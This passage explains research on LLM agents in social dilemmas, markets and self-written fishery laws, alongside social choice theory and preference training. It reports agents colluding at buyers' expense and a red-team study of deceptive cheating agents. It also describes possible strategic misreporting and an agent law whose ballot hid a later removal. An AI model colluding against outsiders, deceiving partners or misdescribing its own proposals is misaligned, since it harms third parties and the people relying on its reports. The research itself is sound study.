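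The researchers ran six language models in every combination, which produced over 50,000 decisions. The six were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. All date from 2024 or 2025. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points.

The agents played four social dilemmas. Two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. In the third, the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business while its owner decides whether to share the returns. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns its price plus 2 and the other earns that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge 2.

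Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem for all the mechanisms except the short form of reputation. If some outcome of a game would leave every player better off than a Nash equilibrium does, each of these mechanisms lets the players obtain that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must also be high enough.

Repetition shows how the proof works. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let δ be the chance of another round after each one, and suppose both agents cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total payoff of 3/(1 − δ), and one that defects now expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is ½ or more. At 0.8, the value in CoopEval, cooperating yields 15 and defecting yields 9.

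Under reputation, future partners punish an agent that cheats. They must distinguish it from an agent that defected only to punish a cheat, and the short record doesn't show the difference. The researchers prove a weaker result for the short record and for any record that covers only the last few rounds, as the one in their experiments did. The better outcome is then a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that agents would have no reason to carry out.

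The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it does not guarantee that agents will reach it. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism, since an agent that expects another to reject a contract loses nothing by rejecting it too.

### Which mechanisms worked

In these scores, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. (The scores for single games follow from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.)

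| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Common fund | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, long record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

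Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Contracts had the highest average score, but their lead over mediation came almost entirely from the common fund, the only game with three players. In every other game, the scores for contracts and mediation were within 0.05 of each other.

Contracts also moved payoff between models. Averaged over the four games, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. An agent that averages above 1 earns more than it would if everyone cooperated, so the extra comes at someone else's expense. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

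Reputation did poorly, although the long record contains the most information. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators are easier to understand, because a contract states the new payoffs and a mediator leaves an agent with only one decision, whether to delegate. Agents have to interpret a record, and CoopEval gave them no way to agree on a norm for judging it. The berry agents did, in effect, have a way to agree, because their classifiers all learned from the same punishments.

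The ranking changes in a stag hunt, a game that needs only coordination. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents averaged nearly 5 points with either form of reputation and 4.3 with contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still often failed to coordinate with contracts, possibly because the extra steps confused them.

### A vote inside the contract

The theorem doesn't cover who writes the contract. In CoopEval, each agent proposes one by setting a payment for each action. For example, "anyone who defects pays 3" would make cooperation the best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The agents then hold an approval vote, in which each marks every proposal it finds acceptable. The proposal with the most marks wins, with ties broken at random, and it takes effect only if every agent signs. Agents choose a mediator in the same way, but each then decides for itself whether to delegate to it.

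The vote solves a coordination problem. If all the proposals stayed open, agents faced with several similar contracts might each sign a different one and end up with none. Requiring signatures protects any agent that dislikes the result. In the earlier example with rules A and B, agent 3 could earn 2 alone but only 1 under the majority's rule, so it would refuse to sign.

Agents usually wrote workable contracts. In the common-fund game, 94 per cent of proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, and 81 per cent did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder, since its two players have different roles. Claude succeeded there 83 per cent of the time and the other models between 50 and 67 per cent. Agents tended to recognise a good proposal, so one was often enough. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 per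 cent of the time, and agents signed winning contracts even more often.

Weaker models had more trouble with mediators. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues think failures to delegate by GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B explain why contracts did better than mediation overall.

Most agents justified their decisions by citing their own payoffs or the best reply to what others would do, and almost never cited conformity to a social norm. They could therefore follow the same rule without valuing it for its own sake.

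### What happens when successful models spread

The averages above assume that all six models are equally common, but people might switch to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, the process that Puelma Touzel applied to competing norms. At each step, they multiplied each model's share of the population by e^(0.1f), where f is its average payoff against the current population, and then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. If one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5 per cent per step.

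| Mechanism | Average score, equal shares | Average score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

(The researchers couldn't run this test for reputation, because agents changed partners every round.)

Without a mechanism, the other models exploited GPT-4o until it died out, and what little cooperation existed disappeared. With a mechanism, models that cooperated with one another earned more and took over. But a high early payoff didn't guarantee survival. In the common-fund game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest, once the models it had profited from became less common.

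The researchers calculated the payoffs in this simulation from three runs of each match-up. Only the mix of models changed, and the models themselves did not learn. The near-perfect scores therefore show what could happen if users abandoned the models that do badly, but a real platform might have to keep serving users who stay with a weak one.

### A harder test in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) reported a test with more opportunities to cheat. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make one of the goods. Making a unit reduced its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other goods raised it by 3. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return. The researchers added 4 programmed cheats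 after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and another 8 after round 150.

| What the researchers added to the market | Honest agents' average total utility |
|---|---|
| A mediator | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 1,352 |
| An automatic regulator that fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Nothing beyond communication | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
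| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 852 |
| The option to pay to punish others | 685 |

Mediation again did well, but agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication alone. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let another 725 expire. They broke 21 per cent of those that came due, despite a penalty of 6, and these breaches made agents warier of signing again. Honest agents had little to gain from a contract, since they would have delivered without one.

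Differences between CoopEval's contracts and the marketplace's could explain the opposite results. In CoopEval, the whole group chose one contract by vote, and the software applied it automatically. In the marketplace, two agents had to negotiate and sign a new contract for each trade, while a mediator chosen by vote was always available and took one step to use.

The baselines also differed. Without a mechanism, CoopEval's agents met only once, whereas the traders dealt with the same neighbours for many rounds, remembered who had cheated and could warn others. The market with only communication therefore already had some repetition and reputation, and honest agents did fairly well in it. Their utility fell only from 318 in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50, when cheats made up almost half the market.

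Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market with cheating agents that also ran on DeepSeek-V3, refining their instructions over six versions. In the most damaging version, the cheating agents cited real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also flooded honest agents with tempting but false offers. Honest agents' utility fell by 13.3 per cent, but the market kept working.

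These figures come from one run per condition. The mildest attack appeared to raise honest agents' utility by 14 per cent, about as much as the strongest one lowered it, so chance could account for part of either change. The gap between contracts and communication alone is only about 7 per cent, so repeating the experiment might reverse it. Mediation's lead of 29 per cent is larger, but it spread the gains less evenly than the regulator did.

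Tewolde warns against generalizing CoopEval's ranking to whole families of mechanisms, because CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each.

### Who enforces the contract

In most of these experiments, the simulation enforced the agreements. Christoffersen and colleagues change the agents' rewards directly, so an agent can't break a contract. Outside a simulation, someone must observe what the agents did, work out who owes what and collect it. Agents with separate owners would have to trust that party, and a mediator would also need authority to act for them.

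Enforcement also requires evidence of who broke the contract. The theorem in *Get It in Writing* assumes that a contract can depend on what every agent did, or that the result of an action reveals who deviated. If any of several agents could have polluted a river unseen, a contract can't ensure that the polluter pays. And agents can't always transfer payoff. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object with sentimental value, which is worth less to the recipient than to the giver.

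A contract may also fail to cover a situation that nobody foresaw. Ng and Shen cite a proof that when contracts are incomplete in this way, no mechanism can lead self-interested agents to the best group outcome. Agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can reach it, which is a reason not to rely on contracts alone.

### Agreements at an outsider's expense

A contract needs the consent of the agents that sign it, but not of others it affects. In the chip game of Hughes and colleagues, contracts let two players trust each other and exclude the third, and whatever the two allies gained came from that third player.

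CoopEval's traveller's dilemma has a similar problem. Tewolde and colleagues describe the players as sellers, and a score of 1 means both charge the highest price instead of undercutting each other. In a real market, this would be price-fixing. The buyers would pay 5 instead of 2, but their loss doesn't affect the score because they aren't players. A contract or mediator that raises the score in this game helps the sellers collude.

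Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion, and Tewolde is now studying whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without helping agents harm third parties. He proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, similar to the model cards that AI companies release. The card would list what the mechanism needs to work, what its designers have proved about it, how it performed in tests and what safety failures they observed.

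## Choosing a rule by combining people's rankings

The buyers who lose from price-fixing have no say in the contract that the sellers sign. A vote can give such people a say, because the people who rank the candidate rules don't have to be the agents that follow them. A city could ask its residents to rank rules for how delivery robots give way to one another on the pavement, then require every company's robots to follow the chosen rule. To choose it, the city needs a social choice rule, which is a procedure that turns the residents' rankings into one decision.

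### A majority against every option

Suppose three residents rank three candidate rules. Under rule A the lighter robot gives way, under rule B the emptier one does, and under rule C the one that arrived second does.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | A | B | C |
| Resident 2 | B | C | A |
| Resident 3 | C | A | B |

Residents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and residents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, but residents 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) introduces its subject with the same three rankings.

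Whichever rule the city adopts, there is another that two of the three residents prefer. An official who puts the rules to the vote two at a time can also produce any result by choosing the order. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

Three agents bargaining with an empty core can cycle in a similar way, because some pair can always earn more by leaving. The residents' cycle comes from their rankings alone and doesn't require such an outside option.

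### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. He considered procedures that take everyone's ranking of a fixed set of options, with ties allowed, and produce a ranking for the group. (He called them social welfare functions, but they use only rankings, unlike the welfare functions in bargaining, which use payoffs.) He set five conditions:

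| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want |
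| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y |

Arrow's theorem is that with more than two options and a finite number of people, no procedure satisfies all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting satisfies every condition except social ordering, which it fails whenever majority preferences form a cycle.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual practical lesson that a procedure for combining rankings has to relax independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. The group's choice between A and B may then depend on where people rank C.

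Arrow's theorem applies to whatever rankings people submit, honest or not. But relaxing independence gives agents an opportunity to gain from dishonest rankings. If the result between A and B depends only on how agents rank those two, an agent that already ranks A above B can do nothing more to help A beat B. If the result also depends on C's position, the agent can try to help A by misreporting where it ranks C.

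### Why some voter can gain by lying

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such openings for manipulation are unavoidable in procedures that pick one winner instead of a full ranking. The lecture notes *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026) call a procedure strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

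The theorem applies when people may submit any ranking of the options, the procedure always picks exactly one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win. Every strategy-proof procedure that meets these conditions is a dictatorship, in which the winner is always the same person's favourite among the options that can win.

So every non-dictatorial procedure of this kind has at least one situation in which some voter gains by lying. The theorem doesn't show how common these situations are or how hard they are to spot. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters may have less incentive to lie when they don't know how others will vote or which procedure will apply. They add that we can't rely on this ignorance, just as we can't rely on hiding how a computer works to keep it secure. Learning agents could be especially hard to keep ignorant. An agent that votes every week, tries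 different ballots and repeats those followed by good results could learn to misreport its preferences without working out why this helps.

The theorem may not apply if designers know something about the voters' preferences. Suppose three fishing agents must set a common catch limit. Their favourite limits are 6, 10 and 12 tons, and each wants the result as close to its favourite as possible. If the limit is the average of their reports, it is about 9.3, and the agent that wants 6 can lower it to about 7.3 by reporting 0. If the limit is the median, it is 10, and reporting 0 doesn't change it. That agent can move the median only by reporting more than 10, which makes the result worse for it. The median is therefore strategy-proof here. The theorem doesn't apply because the agents can't rank the limits in every possible order. For example, no agent whose favourite is 6 would prefer 12 to 10.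 Conitzer and colleagues make the same point about people who rate a chatbot's answers.

### Two ways to count the same ballots

Most choices between rules don't lie along a single line, so designers have to pick a voting method and accept its faults. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
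| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

There is a cycle again. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8.

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda studied in the 18th century, gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins.

The Schulze method looks at chains of majority victories. B loses to A directly, but B beats C and C beats A, which makes a chain from B to A. A chain is only as strong as its weakest victory, measured here by the number of voters on the winning side. For each pair of options, the method compares the strongest chain in each direction:

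| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain the other way | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 12 | B beats C, C beats A: 13 | B |
| B and C | B beats C: 13 | C beats A, A beats B: 12 | B |
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 12 | C beats A: 15 | C |

B comes out ahead of both others and wins. In effect, the method sets aside the narrowest of the three majorities. Under a third well-known method, instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B. The same 23 ballots can therefore elect any of the three options, depending on the method.

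Voters can manipulate both the Borda count and the Schulze method. Under the Borda count, if two of the nine people who rank B first move C from second place to last, C falls to 23 points and B wins. One would be enough if ties were broken alphabetically. Under the Schulze method, the two people who rank the options C, B, A can get their favourite by pretending to prefer A to B. A then beats B by 14 to 9, which makes B's win over C the narrowest in the cycle, so C wins.

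The methods differ more in how they treat near-duplicates, which social choice theorists call clones. Suppose three of five voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. Someone then adds B′, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below it. Three voters now rank the options A, B, B′ and two rank them B, B′, A. The Borda count gives A 6 points, B 7 and B′ 2, so B wins, although a majority still prefers A to either version of B. The Schulze method selects A because it always selects a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head to head.

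Conitzer and colleagues argue that clones (nearly identical options) matter little when people choose between restaurants but a great deal when they choose between a chatbot's answers, because many of those answers differ only slightly. Candidate rules drafted by a language model could have the same problem.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues used the Schulze method for this reason in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Their system, built mostly at Google DeepMind, drafts a statement that a group of people with different political opinions might all endorse. They call it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

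The procedure for one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each of about five participants privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
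4. The machine repeats this to produce several statements. The participants rank them, and the Schulze method picks a winner from these real rankings.
5. Each participant privately criticises the winning statement. The machine drafts revisions using the criticisms, and the group ranks those too.

The machine therefore simulates an election before people hold a real one. Predicting votes lets it compare many more drafts than people would want to read. The real vote then limits the effect of bad predictions.

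The research involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, some of whom supplied training data. Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six to compare the machine with human mediators, and made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise a statement after criticism.

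In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in all, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured whatever they had worked on longer, so in another experiment participants wrote criticisms and then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the criticisms. They preferred the statements from that version.

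People's own opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't rise among 372 other people who only read and rated one another's opinions. They didn't talk to one another, so the comparison doesn't show whether the machine works better than ordinary discussion. Opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation may matter more than whether a human or a machine does it.

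Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the statements didn't neglect minority opinions. The researchers placed each opinion and statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" and calculated how much weight the statements gave the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. The weight of their opinions was 0.29 in the first statements and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones, apparently because minorities had more to criticise.

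Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and for reducing the prison population from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused these shifts. However, participants heard no experts and the machine can't check facts, so its statement may be ill-informed if the opinions it receives are.

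### Criticism and later work

These results date from 2024 and rely on Chinchilla, a language model that was already old by then. Later debate has focused more on the machine's purpose than on its performance. *Computation and Deliberation*, a *Communications of the ACM* blog post, accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Participants in the experiments worked alone and never met, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the chance to build such relationships.

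*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises three critiques from 2025. Volpe argued that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas never held that an organiser should steer discussion towards consensus. Palomo Hernández pointed out that the choices of training data, target and voting method each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argued that such technical fixes can take the politics out of political questions.

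Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this, suggesting that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly rather than because they have come to agree. That answers the worry about false unanimity, but it makes the machine less useful for choosing a rule, because a fair description of a disagreement doesn't settle it. For example, two robots meeting on a narrow pavement would still need a rule for which one gives way.

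Other follow-ups concern scale. The experiments had at most five participants per statement, although Tessler and colleagues think newer models could handle hundreds. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers whether AI mediation could ease a trade-off, described by the political scientist James Fishkin, between broad participation, serious deliberation and an equal say for everyone. A machine can combine thousands of opinions, but each person still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that people delegate deliberation to AI representatives. This would save time, but the representatives might learn to exaggerate their owners' views to get a better result.

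### When human feedback conflicts

Companies that train language models already combine many people's judgments, usually without holding a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The method assumes a single true standard behind everyone's judgments and treats disagreement as noise.

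Conitzer and colleagues argue that people often disagree because they have different values, and that companies should combine their judgments openly, using methods whose faults are known. They expect the resulting system to be fairer, less likely to miss something important, and accepted by more people. Combining conflicting judgments could produce inconsistent behaviour, but they point out that social choice theorists discovered this danger and have spent decades studying how to manage it.

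They propose several places to put the vote:

- Before the reward model learns: a jury ranks each set of answers, and a voting method combines the rankings into one that the reward model learns from.
- After it learns: the reward model predicts ratings for different kinds of people, and an explicit formula combines the predictions for a representative sample of the population.
- When the system answers a question: it drafts many answers and simulates a vote among representative people, much as the Habermas Machine does.

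None of these settles who should be on the jury. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting jurors the way organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect representatives.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider giving each group its own AI system when groups disagree deeply. A minority would then no longer have to live with the majority's choice, but the separate systems might come into conflict when they interacted. This would replace a social choice problem with a bargaining problem, and the researchers suggest it might be best to avoid having several AI systems with competing goals.

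### A hidden Borda count

Pooling people's comparisons is itself a way of voting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting method it amounts to. Standard preference training gives each answer a score u and assumes that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

It then finds the scores that best fit the recorded comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank the answers by Borda count, which they define as the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. Roughly, this is because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted win rate match its actual one. A higher score raises an answer's predicted win rate against every other answer, so the answers that win most often get the highest scores.

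In the five-voter example above, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent and B′ wins 20 per cent. The reward model would therefore score B highest, although 60 per cent of the voters prefer A. Without B′, a near-copy of B, it would have scored A highest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give another example, in which students rate a college-admissions chatbot. Most come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and the other 20 per cent gain 20. Showing it would give users an average benefit of 3.2, but the reward model learns only that four in five prefer not to see it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Preference training ranks answers by average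 benefit in some cases, such as when people's judgments vary randomly around the average in the same way for every answer.

The Borda count rewards false rankings, so people who supply comparisons also have a reason to misreport. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, wider where people seem to disagree. They tested this on data in which some people had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick chatbots. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, the best version scored the harmful answer higher for 13 per cent of these prompts and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

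The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still treats common forms of preference training as "Borda-like" and says they inherit Borda's faults, including the failure to choose a Condorcet winner. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's 2024 objection that an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast number of related answers and changes as the company collects more data. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses the conditions of social choice theory to prove where training methods fail, but holds that the classical theory leaves out distinctive features of alignment.

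### What the rankings leave out

In the grants example, the rankings don't show how much each person cares. Bargaining solutions use that information, but some of them select a different deal if a designer rescales an agent's rewards, even though this leaves the agent's ranking unchanged. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that designers can avoid his impossibility result by collecting grades or comparable measures of benefit, but agents could exaggerate those too.

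A ranking also contains no disagreement point. In the earlier choice between rules A and B, agents 1 and 2 prefer A, while agent 3 earns 1 under A, 3 under B and, in one version, 2 by going its own way. In a negotiation, agent 3 would then reject A. The organisers of a vote could add "no common rule" to the ballot, but this would not give agent 3 a veto under either head-to-head majority votes or the Borda count. Agent 3 would rank the new option between B and A, and the other two would rank it last. A would still beat each alternative by two to one. Under the Borda count, the extra option would lift B into a tie with A at 4 points each, even though no agent had changed its ranking of A and B.

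Unlike a learned convention, a rule that wins a vote may give agents no reason of their own to follow it. If one company trains all the agents, it can build the rule into their rewards, as it does with human feedback. If several companies train them, each has to be willing to train its agents to comply, or someone has to catch and punish agents that don't. Even if all five agents at the lake ranked a 10-ton limit first, each would still gain 6 tons over two months by taking 20 while the others kept to it.

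## Agents that write and vote on their own laws

In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's version of the fishery game, agents write laws as short Python programs, and the simulation runs every law that passes. An agent that exceeds a legal catch limit normally loses the excess automatically, so the group doesn't depend on its members to obey the limit or punish violators.

The five agents fish first and then talk. Each may propose one law per round. A law can change catch limits, fines, the agents' savings, a common treasury, or the list of who is still in the game. The simulation tests each proposal on a copy of the current world. It rejects laws that create resources from nothing or set a catch limit so low that an agent must starve, but it allows laws that remove an agent. The agent that proposed a rejected law can revise it up to twice. The agents then vote, and a law that wins a simple majority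 runs every round until they amend or repeal it.

Voters see a one-sentence summary of the law, which the same language model writes, and a list of the law's immediate effects, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". They don't see the code. If a law would have no immediate effects, they see only the summary.

### Three versions of the lake

As before, the remaining fish double each round up to the lake's capacity, and each agent needs 7 a round. An agent that can't get them from its catch or its savings starves. Rehm varied only the capacity:

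| Version | Capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 in the end | 35 |
| Fatal | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 in the end | 35 |

In the duress version, the early surplus exactly covers the later shortage, so all five agents can survive only if they waste nothing. In the fatal version, fishing alone can't feed five. Once the lake holds 56 fish, five agents that take 7 each leave 21, which regrow to 42. Another round leaves only 7, which regrow to 14, enough for two agents. Four agents would take 28 and leave 28, which regrow to 56, so four could keep fishing indefinitely.

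Each of the eight models played each version five times with laws and five times without, so every percentage below is based on 40 runs. All the agents in a run used the same model. Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, so a group could vote out some of its members and still succeed.

| Successful runs | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.5% | 75.0% |
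| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the standard version could be due to chance. Rehm matched each run that had laws to one that didn't. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3 pairs only the group without them did. Taken alone, a split this uneven would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises p to .211, well above the usual limit of .05.

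The effect of laws also differed greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded without laws but succeeded in four of five runs with them, while Mistral Small 4 succeeded three times without laws and once with them.

### Laws that fail at the vote

Agents in the fatal version could save themselves only by drawing on savings or supporting fewer members. They did think of removing members. Across the three versions, more than a fifth of their 2,171 valid proposals would have removed somebody, at once or later. Few of these laws passed:

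| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the agent named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

In the fatal version, 118 proposals named the agents they would remove, and 91 of those would have removed at least two. The agents who would have been removed voted for such laws 6 per cent of the time, and the agents who would have stayed did so only 18 per cent of the time. With five voters, a law needs three votes, so a group can't remove three or more members unless at least one of those members votes for the law.

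Only one of the 91 proposals passed. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed removing four of the five agents, including itself, and three of those four voted yes. Among the runs with laws in the fatal version, only this one lasted 12 rounds without starvation. The agent's notes in the code described the choice as a fair lottery, but the code sorted the agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had been there equally long, so their order in a list apparently decided who stayed.

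About 98 per cent of removal laws named no one and instead set a criterion, such as a low catch. The trial run then showed which agents met it. In the fatal version, agents without extended reasoning voted for removal laws they had written 66 per cent of the time when the law applied to others, but only 19 per cent when it applied to themselves.

### The same removal on two ballots

The laws that deferred a removal may have passed more often because they were better laws. To check this, Rehm took one law from the records of a run and changed only a few details. The law sets strict catch limits once the stock falls to a set level, then removes any agent that can't get enough fish. In one version the level was high enough to trigger the law at once, so the name of the agent to be removed appeared on the ballot. In the other the level was 10 fish, so nothing would happen yet and the ballot listed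 no effects.

Voters approved the immediate removal 8.3 per cent of the time and the deferred one 54.7 per cent of the time. Rehm also wrote matching laws that helped the same agent by raising its catch limit. Voters approved these 60.1 per cent of the time when the increase was immediate and 63.0 per cent when it was deferred. Approval was about 52 percentage points lower for removal than for the increase when both were immediate, but only 8 points lower when both were deferred.

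Most voters had noticed the removal, since two-thirds of those who saw the deferred law's summary mentioned it when they explained their vote. When Rehm showed voters the full code instead, 80 per cent mentioned it. Approval fell to 35 per cent for the deferred removal and 4 per cent for the immediate one, so voters were still much more likely to approve the removal when it was deferred.

A further experiment separated the effect of delaying a law from the effect of naming the agent it would remove. Some voters were told only that "1 agent" would be removed, and others were told truthfully which agent the deferred law would remove.

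| Votes in favour | Agent not named | Agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later, if the stock falls | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Deferring the law made more difference than naming the agent it would remove. Naming the agent mattered mainly to voters who would be removed themselves. In a deferred law, it cut their support from 54 to 15 per cent, compared with a drop from 56 to 51 per cent among voters when another agent would be removed.

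Delaying a removal changes more than a law's wording, because the removal may never happen. Of the 66 laws of this kind that agents passed across all the experiments, only 24 belonged to runs that later removed a member. A removal is also easier to defend once the lake is nearly empty, so an agent can consistently oppose expelling a colleague today and support a rule for emergencies. The matching laws don't settle whether these differences explain the effect of delay, because raising an agent's catch limit harms nobody, however likely the increase is.

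The effect of the name is a clearer case of ballot wording changing a vote. Adding one true sentence with the name lowered support for the deferred law by 22 points, although the law's code and consequences stayed the same. A careful reader could already work out who was at risk from the information about each agent's catch.

Agents that don't yet know whom a rule will hurt may accept a useful rule that they would later block, just as the agent in the earlier three-agent example could sign a contract before it knew how the vote would go. But they have consented to the risk only if they understand it. In one run with extended reasoning, all five agents approved a law whose ballot listed them all as active and gave no sign that any would be removed. The law's code rechecked each round whether every agent could get enough fish, and two rounds later it removed four of them. The run then lasted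 to the end without starvation.

### What voters are told to value

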